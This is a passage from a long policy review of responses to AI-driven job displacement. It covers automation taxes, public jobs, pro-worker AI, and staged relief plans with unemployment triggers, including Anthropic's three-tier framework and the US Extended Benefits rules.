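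This suggests that much of the harm comes from being jobless in a society that expects people to work. If so, mass unemployment might hurt each person less than unemployment does today. British research supports this. Unemployment did less damage when a person's partner, or others of the same sex in the region, were also out of work. But social expectations may take a generation to change, and the first people to lose their jobs would still have employed neighbors.

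Even people who don't need the money often keep working. In studies of Swedish and US lottery winners, between 85 and 89 percent stayed in work. Many used their winnings to take unpaid leave or shorten their hours.

Chan and colleagues conclude that a UBI is valuable but falls well short of what people would need. Their review excludes UBI trials because most participants had jobs or still needed them, so it relies on comparisons with retirees, lottery winners and similar groups. Their conclusion is a good reason to add something to cash payments, but it does little to justify withholding them until everyone has a job.

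### Public jobs, earlier retirement and shorter weeks

Governments could pay for work that society needs but the market provides too little of, such as looking after the elderly. AI Frontiers suggests subsidizing education and care, and cites South Korea's jobs program for older people, which provided work for about 840,000 people over 60 in 2021. Such jobs give people income, structure and a role, and they could last longer than office work if people continue to prefer human carers.

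The best long-run evidence comes from the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young American men on environmental projects during the Great Depression. Chan and colleagues report that participants lived about a year longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lifetimes. Their wages and employment did not improve in the short run, so someone evaluating the program early might have judged it a failure.

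Public jobs can also distort the rest of the labor market. Citizens of the Gulf states have long had access to government jobs with high pay and light workloads. Many young people stayed unemployed until one opened up rather than work for a private company. When oil prices fell, governments struggled to move people into private jobs. A care program that paid too well could have a similar effect, while one that paid too little would attract few former accountants. Some former accountants would also make poor carers, and patients would suffer.

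Other proposals shorten the hours each person works. If demand for cognitive work fell by 21.5 percent, as cognitive employment does in Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, employers could in principle keep everyone by cutting a 40-hour week to about 31 hours. Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit* program, companies cut hours during recessions instead of laying people off, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. AI Frontiers credits the program with helping Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis.

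The program preserves jobs until demand returns, so it doesn't help if demand never returns. Employers would also have to train and manage more people for the same output, and workers would lose more than a fifth of their pay unless someone made up the difference. If AI can do an entire job more cheaply, a shorter week gives the employer little reason to keep the worker.

Earlier retirement removes people from the labor market instead, and the German finding suggests that the change of status alone could do some good. But retirement speeds up cognitive decline, according to studies that Chan and colleagues review, and a pension that starts at 55 has to last 12 years longer than one that starts at 67. Earlier retirement would also open few jobs for young people if employers were replacing the retirees with AI.

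Dynan and colleagues mention a much happier possibility, in which AI raises most people's earnings and many choose to work less. Hours worked could fall as much as under mass layoffs, but there would probably be little demand for new government programs. An optional pension at 60 would preserve some of that choice for people whose earnings had not risen. A rule that forced everyone to retire at 60 could take just as many people out of work and leave them considerably worse off.

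## The case for steering or slowing automation

The policies discussed so far help people after AI displaces them or build up income for them in advance. Some economists want governments to influence the displacement itself. They think taxes, public spending and regulation can change how fast employers adopt AI and whether they use it to replace workers or assist them.

Slowing AI sacrifices more productivity than steering it. If policy halved diffusion in Korinek and colleagues' substantial case, displacement and the productivity gain would both fall by half. If policy instead kept diffusion the same but reduced worker replacement and increased new task creation to the modest case's rates, net displacement would fall from 0.0675 to 0.03 with no loss of productivity. Steering looks better in this calculation, but a government would have to know which uses of AI to encourage.

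### Why firms might automate too fast

When a machine does a job more cheaply than a person, the economy usually gains enough to compensate the displaced worker. But few displaced workers receive full compensation, and many can't borrow enough to get through the transition.

*Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) studies the borrowing problem. Suppose a clerk's pay drops from $50,000 to $30,000 during a five-year search for a new occupation, then recovers to $45,000. The clerk would like to borrow against the later salary, but few banks would make that loan. A dollar during those five years is therefore worth much more to the clerk than a dollar afterwards. The employer weighs the costs and profits of automating at the market interest rate, which doesn't reflect that difference. Slower automation would leave the clerk with more income in those five years, so even a government that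 didn't care about inequality would have a reason to tax automation for a time.

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo 2024) shows how a temporary tax on automation protects workers. If a machine can do a clerk's work for $40,000 a year, clerks can't earn more than that for long, because employers would buy the machine instead. A 10 percent tax on the machine raises that limit to $44,000. Early on, the machine is only slightly cheaper than the clerk, so the economy loses little by using fewer machines. As clerks retire or move to other work, the tax protects fewer people, and the government phases it out.

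Both studies fit their models to the automation of routine work in the United States since the 1980s, such as clerical and factory jobs. The welfare effects below compare the best tax with no tax, and express the difference as a permanent change in what people can consume:

| Result | Beraja and Zorzi | Lehr and Restrepo |
|---|---|---|
| Tax at the start | About 5 percent | 7 to 16 percent, depending on how well workers can save, borrow and share risk |
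| Later path | 7 percent after a decade, about zero by year 25 | Gradual decline, to 1 percent by 2020 in the fastest phase-out |
| Effect on displaced workers | +0.80 percent | +2 to 4 percentage points |
| Effect on other current workers | −0.19 percent | −1 to 2 percentage points |

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, automation takes 22 years to get halfway to its final level with the tax, up from 16 without it. Future workers lose 0.08 percent, and society as a whole gains 0.20 percent. For a household that spends $60,000 a year, a gain of that size is worth $120. The two studies rely on the same estimates of how wages in routine jobs changed, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

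Beraja and Zorzi calculate that a government would have to give the average affected worker about $20,000 in wage supplements to match what displaced workers gain from the tax. For ten million workers, that would be $200 billion. The tax avoids this public expense but lowers other people's real incomes.

### Limits of a temporary tax

Lehr and Restrepo's argument for taxing automation depends on how hard it is for governments to identify the workers in affected jobs. If governments could pay those workers directly, they could help them without discouraging useful machines. But a tax has a similar problem, because officials have to identify the machines that replace people. Extra help for everyone who loses a job in a fast-shrinking occupation would avoid much of both problems and weaken the case for the tax.

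The result also doesn't justify slowing AI research. Lehr and Restrepo find that if the technology itself had advanced 50 percent more slowly, welfare would have been 0.42 percent lower, even without an automation tax. Slower invention delays the most valuable machines along with the rest, while a tax can fall mainly on machines that save little and raises money that the government can return to households.

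A tax that delayed a four-year disruption from AI by a year or two would still leave most of the affected workers in disrupted routine jobs. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that only 2.7 percent of workers in such jobs move to unaffected ones each year, and they assume that generational turnover replaces another 2 percent. At those rates, about a fifth of the original workers have left after five years, and a little over half after 16.

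A small tax also does little once machines are very cheap. If an AI system can do a paralegal's $60,000 job for $6,000, a 10 percent tax raises the cost to $6,600. The tax would have to be 400 percent for the paralegal to compete at even half the old salary. The rates in these studies suit machines that cost nearly as much as the people they replace, as many industrial robots did.

### When layoffs cost other firms their customers

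*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a different reason for a tax. Workers are also customers, so a firm that lays people off reduces other firms' sales.

Suppose a worker costs $100 for a task and AI costs $30, so automating the task saves the firm $70. Suppose also that displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay and would have spent half of the pay they don't recover on the industry's products. Each automated task then reduces the industry's sales by $35. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales.

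In the model, each firm keeps automating until the cost of fitting AI into one more task reaches $66.50, which is the saving from automating the task minus the sales the firm itself loses. If the firms decided together, they would stop at $35. They automate 1.9 times as much as would maximize their combined profits. Firms that foresee this still automate too much, because automating is each firm's best choice whatever the others do, and an agreement to hold back would collapse. A tax equal to the sales each firm costs its rivals, or $31.50 per task, would correct this in the model. It would more than double the price of the AI, so the tax under this theory is much higher than under the other two.

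These numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real industry well. Employees of ten insurance companies, for example, don't spend half their pay on insurance. The assumption is more plausible for the whole economy, but central banks and governments can respond when total spending falls. The loss would also shrink if displaced workers recovered more of their pay, so good wage insurance or unemployment benefits would remove part of the reason for the tax. The model still explains why individual companies' promises of restraint would probably fail.

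### Steering toward tools that help workers

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) examines which innovations are good for workers. This depends partly on the technology and partly on the market for what it produces. Korinek's plain-language account of this work, INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, contrasts self-driving vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with headsets that guide less-skilled workers through complex tasks. An innovation is also more likely to help workers if customers buy much more when the price falls, a large share of the proceeds goes to workers' pay, and the workers who gain are relatively poor.

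Steering is most valuable where the safety net works badly, because good jobs can then provide support that transfers cannot. It also becomes more valuable at first as AI reduces the value of labor. Korinek and Stiglitz find that past a certain point the benefit declines and the best policy shifts toward redistribution, because making labor slightly more useful does little for people whose labor is worth almost nothing. INET presents steering as a way to buy time to build the institutions that an economy with little paid work would need. Steering would be of little use to a government that expected wages to collapse within a few years.

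In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) are more confident that there is time, because they doubt that AGI is close. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Many useful inventions don't do this, because they automate a task or let beginners do experts' work, as satellite navigation did in taxi driving. Of the five kinds of technology in the paper, only the kind that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker.

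They describe three imaginary tools for aircraft maintenance, two of which would keep planes flying but affect mechanics differently. One gives such detailed instructions that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the job, so airlines no longer need certified mechanics. The other makes an experienced mechanic's expertise more valuable by suggesting tests, filling in the paperwork and generating practice cases.

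Companies may prefer tools that make workers easier to replace, even when those tools are less productive than pro-worker ones. Experienced staff who are hard to replace can bargain for a share of the profits, so managers have a reason to buy such tools, and developers build what those managers want. Acemoglu and colleagues add that much of the AI field treats machines that exceed all human abilities as its highest goal. They call their view that firms are neglecting pro-worker tools an informal assessment, so this part of the argument needs better evidence.

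They also argue that AI makes mistakes too often to work alone but can still help an expert, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. This is true of many current uses, but it becomes a weaker basis for policy as AI grows more reliable.

Government purchasing is the most practical tool for advocates of steering automation. Public insurance pays 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spend on health care, and governments fund 92 percent of school spending up to age 18. For instance, Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, could pay for care that nurse practitioners provide with AI support. Public money can also spread a technology quickly. After a 2009 law introduced payments for hospitals that adopted electronic health records and penalties for those that did not, the share using them rose from about 10 percent to nearly all in less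 than a decade. This does not show, however, that officials can pick the version of a technology that makes workers more valuable.

### Taxes on hiring, training and equipment

Acemoglu and colleagues report that the US tax code places a much heavier burden on firms that hire people than on firms that invest in algorithms to automate work. The finding comes from earlier research by Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo. Companies can immediately deduct both wages and most equipment costs from their profits, so the difference comes largely from payroll and income taxes on wages.

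An employer who pays a $60,000 salary also owes $4,590 in payroll tax, at a rate of 7.65 percent, but owes no such tax on software that does the same work. Abolishing the employer's share would change the relative price of people and machines as much as a 7.65 percent tax on machines would, a rate within the range that the two studies of gradual automation recommend. The government would then have to find another way to raise that money, which pays for pensions and Medicare.

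Tax rules also put training at a disadvantage. Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, whose proposal Anthropic included in its October 2025 list, points out that a business can write off an AI system immediately but faces many restrictions on deducting training costs. An employer can give a worker only $5,250 a year in tax-free educational assistance. Sharfuddin would abolish the cap and let firms deduct the cost of all job-related training immediately.

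Neither change requires anyone to decide whether a piece of software replaces workers or assists them. Both would make sense even if AI had little effect on jobs, provided the government could replace the revenue. But both are too small to prevent mass displacement by AI that costs a tenth as much as a person.

### Retention credits, automation taxes and limits on layoffs

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic proposes tax credits, available even when unemployment is normal, for companies that adopt AI and move workers into substantially different roles instead of dismissing them. A credit for every worker a company kept would waste a lot of money. If a firm with 1,000 workers would have cut 100, and a $5,000 credit for each worker it keeps persuades it to cut only 50, the government pays $4.75 million to save 50 jobs, or $95,000 per job. Requiring a different role reduces this waste but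 gives employers a reason to invent new job titles.

The framework acknowledges that such credits can prop up unproductive firms and that fraud and noncompliance are a problem. During the pandemic, a US tax credit for employers who kept their staff attracted widespread fraudulent claims. A retention credit is easier to defend during a short shock, when the jobs are likely to become useful again, than when AI has permanently reduced the need for them.

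A few governments have tried or considered taxing automation. Beraja and Zorzi mention that South Korea reduced its tax credits for automation, Nevada taxed autonomous vehicles, and Geneva's parliament proposed a tax on automated cashiers. These measures target equipment that officials can identify fairly easily. General-purpose AI is harder to tax this way because a company can use one subscription both to draft letters for its staff and to replace its call center. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier debates even covered whether robots could count as taxable persons.

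Researchers also disagree about the timing. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile once cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. Lehr and Restrepo would start earlier, so that workers who can save have time to do so before their pay falls.

In a recession-level disruption, with unemployment of about 10 percent, Anthropic would go further and support regulations and incentives that manage how fast individual firms displace workers. It insists that these apply uniformly, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose its market to competitors. This is a notable concession from a company that sells AI, though a rule that bound every competitor would cost it less than acting alone. The framework does not specify how much displacement a firm could cause in a year or how a regulator would measure it.

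If the rule capped layoffs at 5 percent of staff a year, a company could still shrink faster by not replacing people who quit. Existing workers would be safer, but applicants would find fewer openings. Groups at the IMF workshop expected a similar result where licenses and unions protect older staff. A cap on total job losses would also limit cuts made by leaving jobs unfilled, but it would force failing companies to keep staff they could not afford.

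A rule that starts at 10 percent unemployment would also take effect only after millions of people had lost their jobs. Waiting avoids the cost of slowing AI if the disruption turns out to be mild, but it misses the early period, when Lehr and Restrepo find that slowing automation costs least.

### Telling replacement from assistance in advance

Critics doubt that officials can predict what a technology will do to jobs. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* notes that in 1964 the laser's inventor called it "a solution seeking a problem". AI can correct a worker's marketing leaflet or produce the whole leaflet, which may free the worker to do something more valuable. A company that automates may also sell more and hire more people, or its suppliers may hire more. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) reports a similar criticism by the economist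 Joshua Gans of Acemoglu and colleagues' plan. Gans argues that a technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions, not on a government's design.

The aircraft example supports the critics more than it was meant to. An airline could buy the tool that assists expert mechanics and then hire lower-paid people to use it. The outcome depends on how the airline staffs its hangar, which a regulator can't see by inspecting the software. This is a serious objection to automation taxes and to subsidies for particular kinds of AI, but a much weaker one to lower payroll taxes or better treatment of training.

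The Economic Innovation Group also warns that large AI companies, which know far more about the technology than regulators do, could shape complicated rules to keep out smaller rivals. Instead of such rules, it favors helping the workers who lose out. It cites the automatic telephone switch, which replaced many women working as operators. Many of them never found comparable jobs, but later groups of young women found other work, and the technology led to modern telecommunications. The example is a good argument against banning a technology but a weaker one against delaying it temporarily, because the existing operators bore most of the harm and more time to find other work might have helped them.

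Delay can also do harm outside the labor market. If AI that screens for cancer were rolled out more slowly, some jobs would be protected, but some patients would die as a result. A general tax on AI would therefore be a poor way to protect office workers, because it would also slow medical uses like this one.

### Making a delay temporary and enforceable

A temporary tax on automation may last longer than intended. Colombia faced a similar choice in 1990, when it opened its economy to imports. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best policy would have kept tariffs at a quarter of their initial level after ten years. The government instead made most of the cuts within two years, partly because it feared that opponents would stop a gradual reform halfway. People whose jobs depended on an automation tax would likewise have reason to fight its removal. Workers who expect protection also have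 less reason to look for another occupation, so Lehr and Restrepo recommend a faster phase-out when workers respond this way.

Foreign competition makes delay harder to enforce. If the United States slowed automation in accounting or software, clients could buy from countries that hadn't slowed it. A government could tax those imports, but customs officers can't tell whether a person or an AI system prepared a set of accounts abroad. Hospitals and schools face much less foreign competition, and governments already pay most of their bills or set many of their rules. Slowing automation is most practical there, although many of the office workers most exposed to AI have jobs in other sectors.

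## The case for staged plans with automatic triggers

Some economists and AI companies argue that governments don't have to decide now which scenario to prepare for. Governments would adopt the measures that help in any scenario, design the more drastic ones in advance, and start those when economic conditions call for them. The most ambitious plans rely on triggers, which start a policy without a new vote when an indicator such as the unemployment rate crosses a set threshold.

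The idea grew out of Korinek's 2023 argument for preparing for several scenarios at once. Korinek proposed small basic incomes that governments could enlarge later, and teams of experts who would keep revising the odds of each scenario. Politicians would still have to decide when to enlarge a program. In a June 2025 presentation to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, Korinek (2025) called it "crunch time" for scenario planning. He asked officials what their organizations should do if they knew that AGI would arrive within one to five years.

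Anthropic's June 2026 framework cites three papers that Korinek co-wrote and goes further by attaching a set of policies to each of three levels of unemployment. A month later, Dynan and colleagues suggested laws with automatic triggers. One would start a version of Trade Adjustment Assistance if unemployment stayed above a set level. Another would have the government start buying company shares if capital's share of national income rose too high.

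### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic chose unemployment as its main trigger because the public understands it and the government measures it regularly. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the framework, adds that if growth and unemployment rise together, high unemployment is the strongest sign that much of society isn't sharing in the gains.

| Tier | Unemployment | What the tier adds |
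|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 percent, with more job changes than usual | Capital accounts, wage insurance, easier licensing, tax credits for retaining staff, training grants, job matching |
| 2 | About 10 percent | Longer unemployment benefits, aid for workers in hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people without benefits, rules on how fast firms displace workers |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Income support that can last for years, new taxes, basic income or shared ownership, more public spending on care and community work |

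Anthropic puts capital accounts in the first tier because they need years to grow. It would extend the new federal accounts for children to young adults and workers in exposed occupations, and eventually to everyone of working age. People could withdraw money to retrain or move. The accounts can currently hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants to allow shares in AI companies. Anthropic has an interest in this change. Brookings reported in June that the company was preparing what could be one of the largest stock offerings in history.

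In the second tier, the monthly payments would be higher for people who take jobs in fields short of workers, such as health care, teaching and construction. In the third, unemployment benefits would gradually move toward the same amount for everyone. Anthropic argues that paying a former lawyer more than a former clerk becomes hard to justify once both have been out of work for years.

The third tier is the least developed. Anthropic lists possible taxes and ways to share income but says it is not yet ready to advocate specific ones, so a legislature could not write this tier into law today.

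The start of the third tier is also unclear, because the framework does not specify which past peak in US unemployment applies. Unemployment peaked at about 25 percent in 1933, 10.8 percent in 1982 and 14.8 percent in April 2020. In the extreme case of the model that Anthropic published three months later, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent in 2030. That economy would still be in the second tier unless the 1982 peak applies.

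As conditions approach the third tier, Anthropic expects to phase out some of the earlier measures that tie income to a job, but it does not name them. Tax credits for companies that retain staff are an obvious candidate. Wage insurance would be another because it pays only people who find work, but Anthropic would make it more generous in the third tier. A government that adopted the framework would have to decide which measures to end, and companies that received the credits would lobby to keep them.

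The tiers are also less automatic than the word "trigger" suggests. Only the extensions of unemployment benefits would start without a further decision. Anthropic describes each tier as a way to gain time to judge whether the next one is necessary.

### Other staged plans and pending bills

OpenAI, which has a commercial stake in these policies, proposes something similar. Its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* calls for repairing existing programs first and then defining thresholds at which extra support begins. According to The Decoder, the package includes more flexible unemployment benefits, rapid cash assistance and training vouchers, all of which would end once conditions stabilize. OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

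The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* welcomes the proposal but reports on a paper that urges Congress to expand programs for all displaced workers, including those who can't prove they lost their jobs to AI. An unemployment trigger suits this approach because it depends on how many people are out of work, whatever the cause.

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which three House Democrats introduced in August, has the most detailed trigger of any pending bill. It would tax large AI companies and spend the money on jobs in areas such as child care, housing and infrastructure. According to PRIA's summary, a company would owe 2 percent of the value of the tokens it processes or 3 percent of its revenue from AI services, whichever is more. These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent and rise with unemployment above that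 level. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which adds to the official count people who have stopped looking for work because they believe no jobs are available. U-4 is usually only a few tenths of a point above the official rate.

Two large unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, support the bill, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Another supporter, the computer scientist Serena Booth, points out that the tax would raise little money if AI companies turned out to be wrong about replacing millions of jobs. The program would therefore adjust to AI's success as well as to unemployment. But AI companies could do well while unemployment stayed low, and the bill would then fund many new public jobs when few people needed them.

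Another proposal has a higher threshold and a weaker response. Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026) reported in February that Senator Brian Schatz was planning a bill that would take effect if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters. Regulators and federal grant and loan programs would then have to prioritize employment in their decisions. The bill's effect could be large or small, depending on how agencies interpreted that instruction.

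Most other bills have no stages. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026, mainly aimed at improving data or supporting training. It recommends policies that governments can scale up as AI's effects grow. Some later bills would apply in full from the start. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to give Americans shares in them.

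A complete trigger specifies an indicator, a threshold, how long conditions must last, a response and an exit. None of the proposals is precise about all five:

| Proposal | Indicator and threshold | Duration | Response | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unemployment of about 10 percent, then above historical peaks | Not specified | Second and third tiers | Some measures end, but it does not name them |
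| OpenAI | Thresholds still to be defined | Not specified | Cash, training, wage insurance | When conditions stabilize |
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act | U-4 above 5 percent | Not specified in PRIA's summary | Higher AI tax, more money for jobs | Tax rates fall with unemployment |
| Schatz's planned bill | Unemployment above 5.5 percent | Two quarters | Agencies give priority to employment | Not reported |
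| Dynan and colleagues | Unemployment or capital share, levels open | Unemployment must persist | Adjustment assistance or public share purchases | Not specified |

### How Extended Benefits works

The United States has had an automatic trigger for unemployment benefits since 1970. When unemployment in a state is high enough, the Extended Benefits program adds 13 weeks to the regular 26, and in some states another 7 if unemployment rises further.

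*Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization*, by Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, describes the rules for providing extra weeks of unemployment benefits. Every state must use a trigger based on the insured unemployment rate, which is the number of people receiving regular benefits divided by the number of jobs the insurance covers. The extra weeks begin when this rate averages at least 5 percent over 13 weeks and is at least 20 percent higher than in the same period of the previous two years.

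States can add a trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which also counts job seekers who don't receive benefits. The three-month average must reach 6.5 percent for the first 13 weeks of extra benefits and 8 percent for the other 7. It must also be at least 10 percent higher than in the same period of one of the previous two years. Once a state's extra benefits begin, they continue for at least 13 weeks, and once they stop, they can't restart for at least 13 weeks.

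The mandatory trigger is hard to reach because few unemployed people receive benefits. In 2018, only 28 percent did. If that share stayed the same while unemployment rose to 10 percent, fewer than 3 percent of the labor force would receive regular benefits. The share rises during recessions, when layoffs account for more of the unemployment, but the national insured unemployment rate peaked at only 3.3 percent in the 1990–91 recession and 3 percent in the 2001 recession. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that benefit claims have not been rising with unemployment in 2026, which would make this trigger even less sensitive.

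The optional trigger works better but can still activate late. National unemployment did not reach 6.5 percent until October 2008, ten months into the Great Recession.

The program is also uneven across states. The federal government normally pays only half the cost of the extra weeks, so many states don't adopt the optional trigger. No more than 11 had it at any time, except between 2009 and 2013, when the federal government paid the whole cost. The mandatory trigger is easier to reach in states where more of the unemployed receive regular benefits. In 2018, those benefits reached 63 percent of the short-term unemployed in New Jersey but only 11 percent in North Carolina, so with the same total unemployment, New Jersey would reach the threshold long before North Carolina.

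The comparison with earlier years causes a more serious problem when unemployment stays high for years. Suppose a state's rate jumps from 5 to 10 percent and stays there. In the first two years, the state qualifies because at least one of the earlier rates was much lower. In the third year, both earlier rates are 10 percent, so the current rate would have to reach 11 percent. The extra benefits stop even though jobs are no easier to find. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, the higher unemployment rate would become the program's baseline after two years.

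### Repairing the trigger

Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose five reforms:

- make more unemployed people eligible for regular benefits and encourage them to claim
- have the federal government pay the full cost of Extended Benefits
- remove the comparison with earlier years
- provide up to 60 weeks of benefits in total when a state's unemployment passes 9 percent, and 73 weeks when it passes 10 percent
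- add $50 a week to everyone's benefits while the program is active in their state

They simulated the last three reforms in a recession similar to the one that began in 2007. The reforms cost $28.5 billion a year while unemployment was above 6.5 percent, and $17.6 billion of that was the extra $50 a week. In a much deeper recession, the cost rose to $52.8 billion.

They do not expect these changes to boost the economy much. Even at the peak of the simulated recession, two thirds of the unemployed had been out of work for less than 26 weeks, so longer benefits would not affect them yet. This result comes from past recessions, in which most people found work fairly quickly. If AI kept people out of work for years, longer benefits would reach many more of them and cost far more.

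Anthropic cites this work when it calls for extensions that start automatically and follow the same rule in every state, but it does not adopt the stages at 9 and 10 percent or set its own.

A trigger would act faster if it responded to a rise in unemployment rather than a high level. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule that starts aid when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its lowest level of the past year. Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber tested this approach in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* and found that it often gave false alarms when applied to each state separately, partly because early estimates of state unemployment are inaccurate. It was much more reliable when applied to the whole country. But a national rule could miss job losses from AI that are concentrated in a few cities.

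Acting early also has a drawback. The Sahm rule can trigger when unemployment is still very low, so more of the money goes out while jobs are fairly easy to find. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* finds that extending benefits raises unemployment substantially when their duration is short, but has minimal effects when it is already long. An early trigger would usually extend benefits while their duration is still short.

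Governments also need a rule for people still receiving extra weeks of benefits when the program ends. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues distinguish a hard landing, in which these people lose their remaining weeks at once, from a soft one, in which they keep some or all of them. A soft landing costs more, but people don't lose all their remaining weeks because unemployment fell slightly elsewhere in the state.

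### How an unemployment trigger can miss disruption

In Dynan and colleagues' worst case, unemployment rises by 2 percentage points and labor force participation falls by 4 percentage points over 30 years. If 620 of every 1,000 adults are working or looking for work at the start, and unemployment is 4.5 percent, 592 have jobs. After the change, the labor force is 580, unemployment is 6.5 percent, and 542 have jobs.

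About 50 of the original 592 jobs have disappeared, a loss of 8 percent. Dynan and colleagues put the loss at 6 percent, apparently by adding the two changes together. Unemployment stays far below Anthropic's second threshold because 40 people stopped looking for work and left the labor force. If they had kept looking, the rate would be 12.5 percent, well above the threshold.

The Sahm rule would miss this case too, because unemployment rises by less than 0.1 point a year. The U-4 measure in the House bill would help only a little. It includes people who have given up looking for work only if they searched within the past year, so it leaves out someone who stopped two years ago.

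A threshold of 5.5 percent would eventually catch the change. But US unemployment has averaged slightly more than that since 1948, so the threshold would also be met in many ordinary years. This is tolerable if the response is mild or grows gradually, as the House bill's tax rates do, but such a threshold would be a poor way to start a large permanent program.

The problem is different in the substantial case of the September 2026 model. Unemployment in 2030 is only 4.6 percent, which is within Anthropic's first tier. But the labor share has fallen by about 4 percentage points, so workers as a group receive only about 1 percent more than they would have without AI, while owners of capital receive 19 percent more. An unemployment trigger would not respond to this shift. The share-buying trigger that Dynan and colleagues suggest could respond if its threshold were low enough.

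Anthropic recognizes the general problem and wants governments to watch labor force participation, underemployment, wages and the labor share as well, but it sets no thresholds for these measures.

### Other indicators and their delays

| Indicator | What it catches | Usual delay | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims for unemployment benefits | Layoffs | Less than a week | People who don't claim or have never had a job |
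| Unemployment rate | People looking for work | About a week after the month ends, longer for states | People who stop looking, and pay cuts |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job | Lost jobs, whether or not people keep looking | About a week after the month ends | Young people, and pay cuts |
| Labor share | Shifts of income from workers to owners | More than a month after the quarter ends, with later revisions | Which workers lose |
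| Detailed pay by occupation | Pay cuts in exposed jobs | Almost a year | Anything recent |

The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job would be a better main indicator of lasting disruption than the unemployment rate. It reflects job losses even when people stop looking for work, and it leaves out most students and retirees, so an aging population affects it less. But it would miss workers in their early twenties, who may be among the first that AI harms. In testimony to a Senate committee, Palagashvili cited two studies that found weaker entry into highly exposed occupations among people aged 22 to 25, without a broad rise in unemployment among exposed workers. A separate trigger for young people could detect this, but surveys reach relatively few of them, so statisticians would need to average several months of data.

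Averaging reduces false alarms but adds to the delay. In the extreme case of the 2026 model, unemployment rises from around 4 percent to 11.9 percent, mostly within three years, at roughly 0.2 point a month. If a law required two quarters above the threshold, the rate would rise another 1.2 points before its measures began, putting about two million more people out of work.

Governments could combine several indicators, but they would have to choose how many must fire before a program starts. Suppose each of three indicators gives a false alarm in 1 year out of 20, independently of the others. A program that starts when any one of them fires would begin needlessly in about 1 year out of 7. If all three had to fire, there would be almost no false alarms, but the program would rarely start when the labor share fell while unemployment stayed low.

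Giving each policy its own trigger makes more sense than using one trigger for an entire tier. Rising unemployment could extend benefits for people looking for work. A falling employment rate could start payments to people who have stopped looking, and a falling labor share could increase deposits into capital accounts. A false alarm would then start only one program. Legislators would also have to explain which harm each program is meant to address.

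### What governments need before a trigger can work

An unemployment trigger can work without data on AI, but choosing the right response requires that data, because the unemployment rate can look the same in a recession as in a lasting loss of demand for a skill. Anthropic wants governments to collect data on how often and how intensively firms use AI, and on how productivity differs between heavy users and other firms. It also proposes requiring AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their systems and how this affects workers.

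Current sources fall well short of what an automatic trigger requires. Brookings notes that existing trackers rely on indirect signs, such as layoffs in exposed occupations, and can't show directly that AI was a primary cause. A 2025 report from the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026) counted 54,694 lost jobs for which AI was cited as a factor, about 5 percent of the job cuts announced that year. That figure depends on the reasons companies chose to give, so it would be a bad basis for a trigger.

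Members of both parties support better statistics. A bill by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, would add questions about AI use at work to federal surveys (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). The House bill that includes the AI tax would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year for similar work. Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) describes a proposal to spend $6 million over five years on contests to forecast AI's effects on the labor market. Forecasts could give agencies time to prepare, but letting forecasts trigger payments automatically would be risky.

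Staged plans also need someone to interpret the data. Anthropic proposes a small government unit that would track AI's spread through each sector, test how well institutions could absorb a shock, and warn policymakers when a response might be necessary. It compares this unit to the Council of Economic Advisers, which the US government created for the transition after the Second World War. New York has taken a step in this direction with its FutureWorks Commission of business leaders, unions and policy experts, which will recommend ways to protect workers. Even if a temporary commission designs a trigger, a permanent office would have to check whether the indicator still measures what legislators intended.

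Finally, agencies must be able to pay people quickly. In 2020, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many state computer systems could not calculate supplements based on each person's former wage. As a result, many low-paid workers received more in benefits than they had earned at work. An automatic trigger, even one that activated on time, would have had to rely on the same systems.

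Anthropic's second tier would be harder still to deliver, because some payments would go to people who have never had a job. Unemployment offices have no wage records for them and would have to check their identity and job search in some other way. Many other countries would start with much less. The framework cites an estimate that only 52 percent of the world's population has any social protection coverage.

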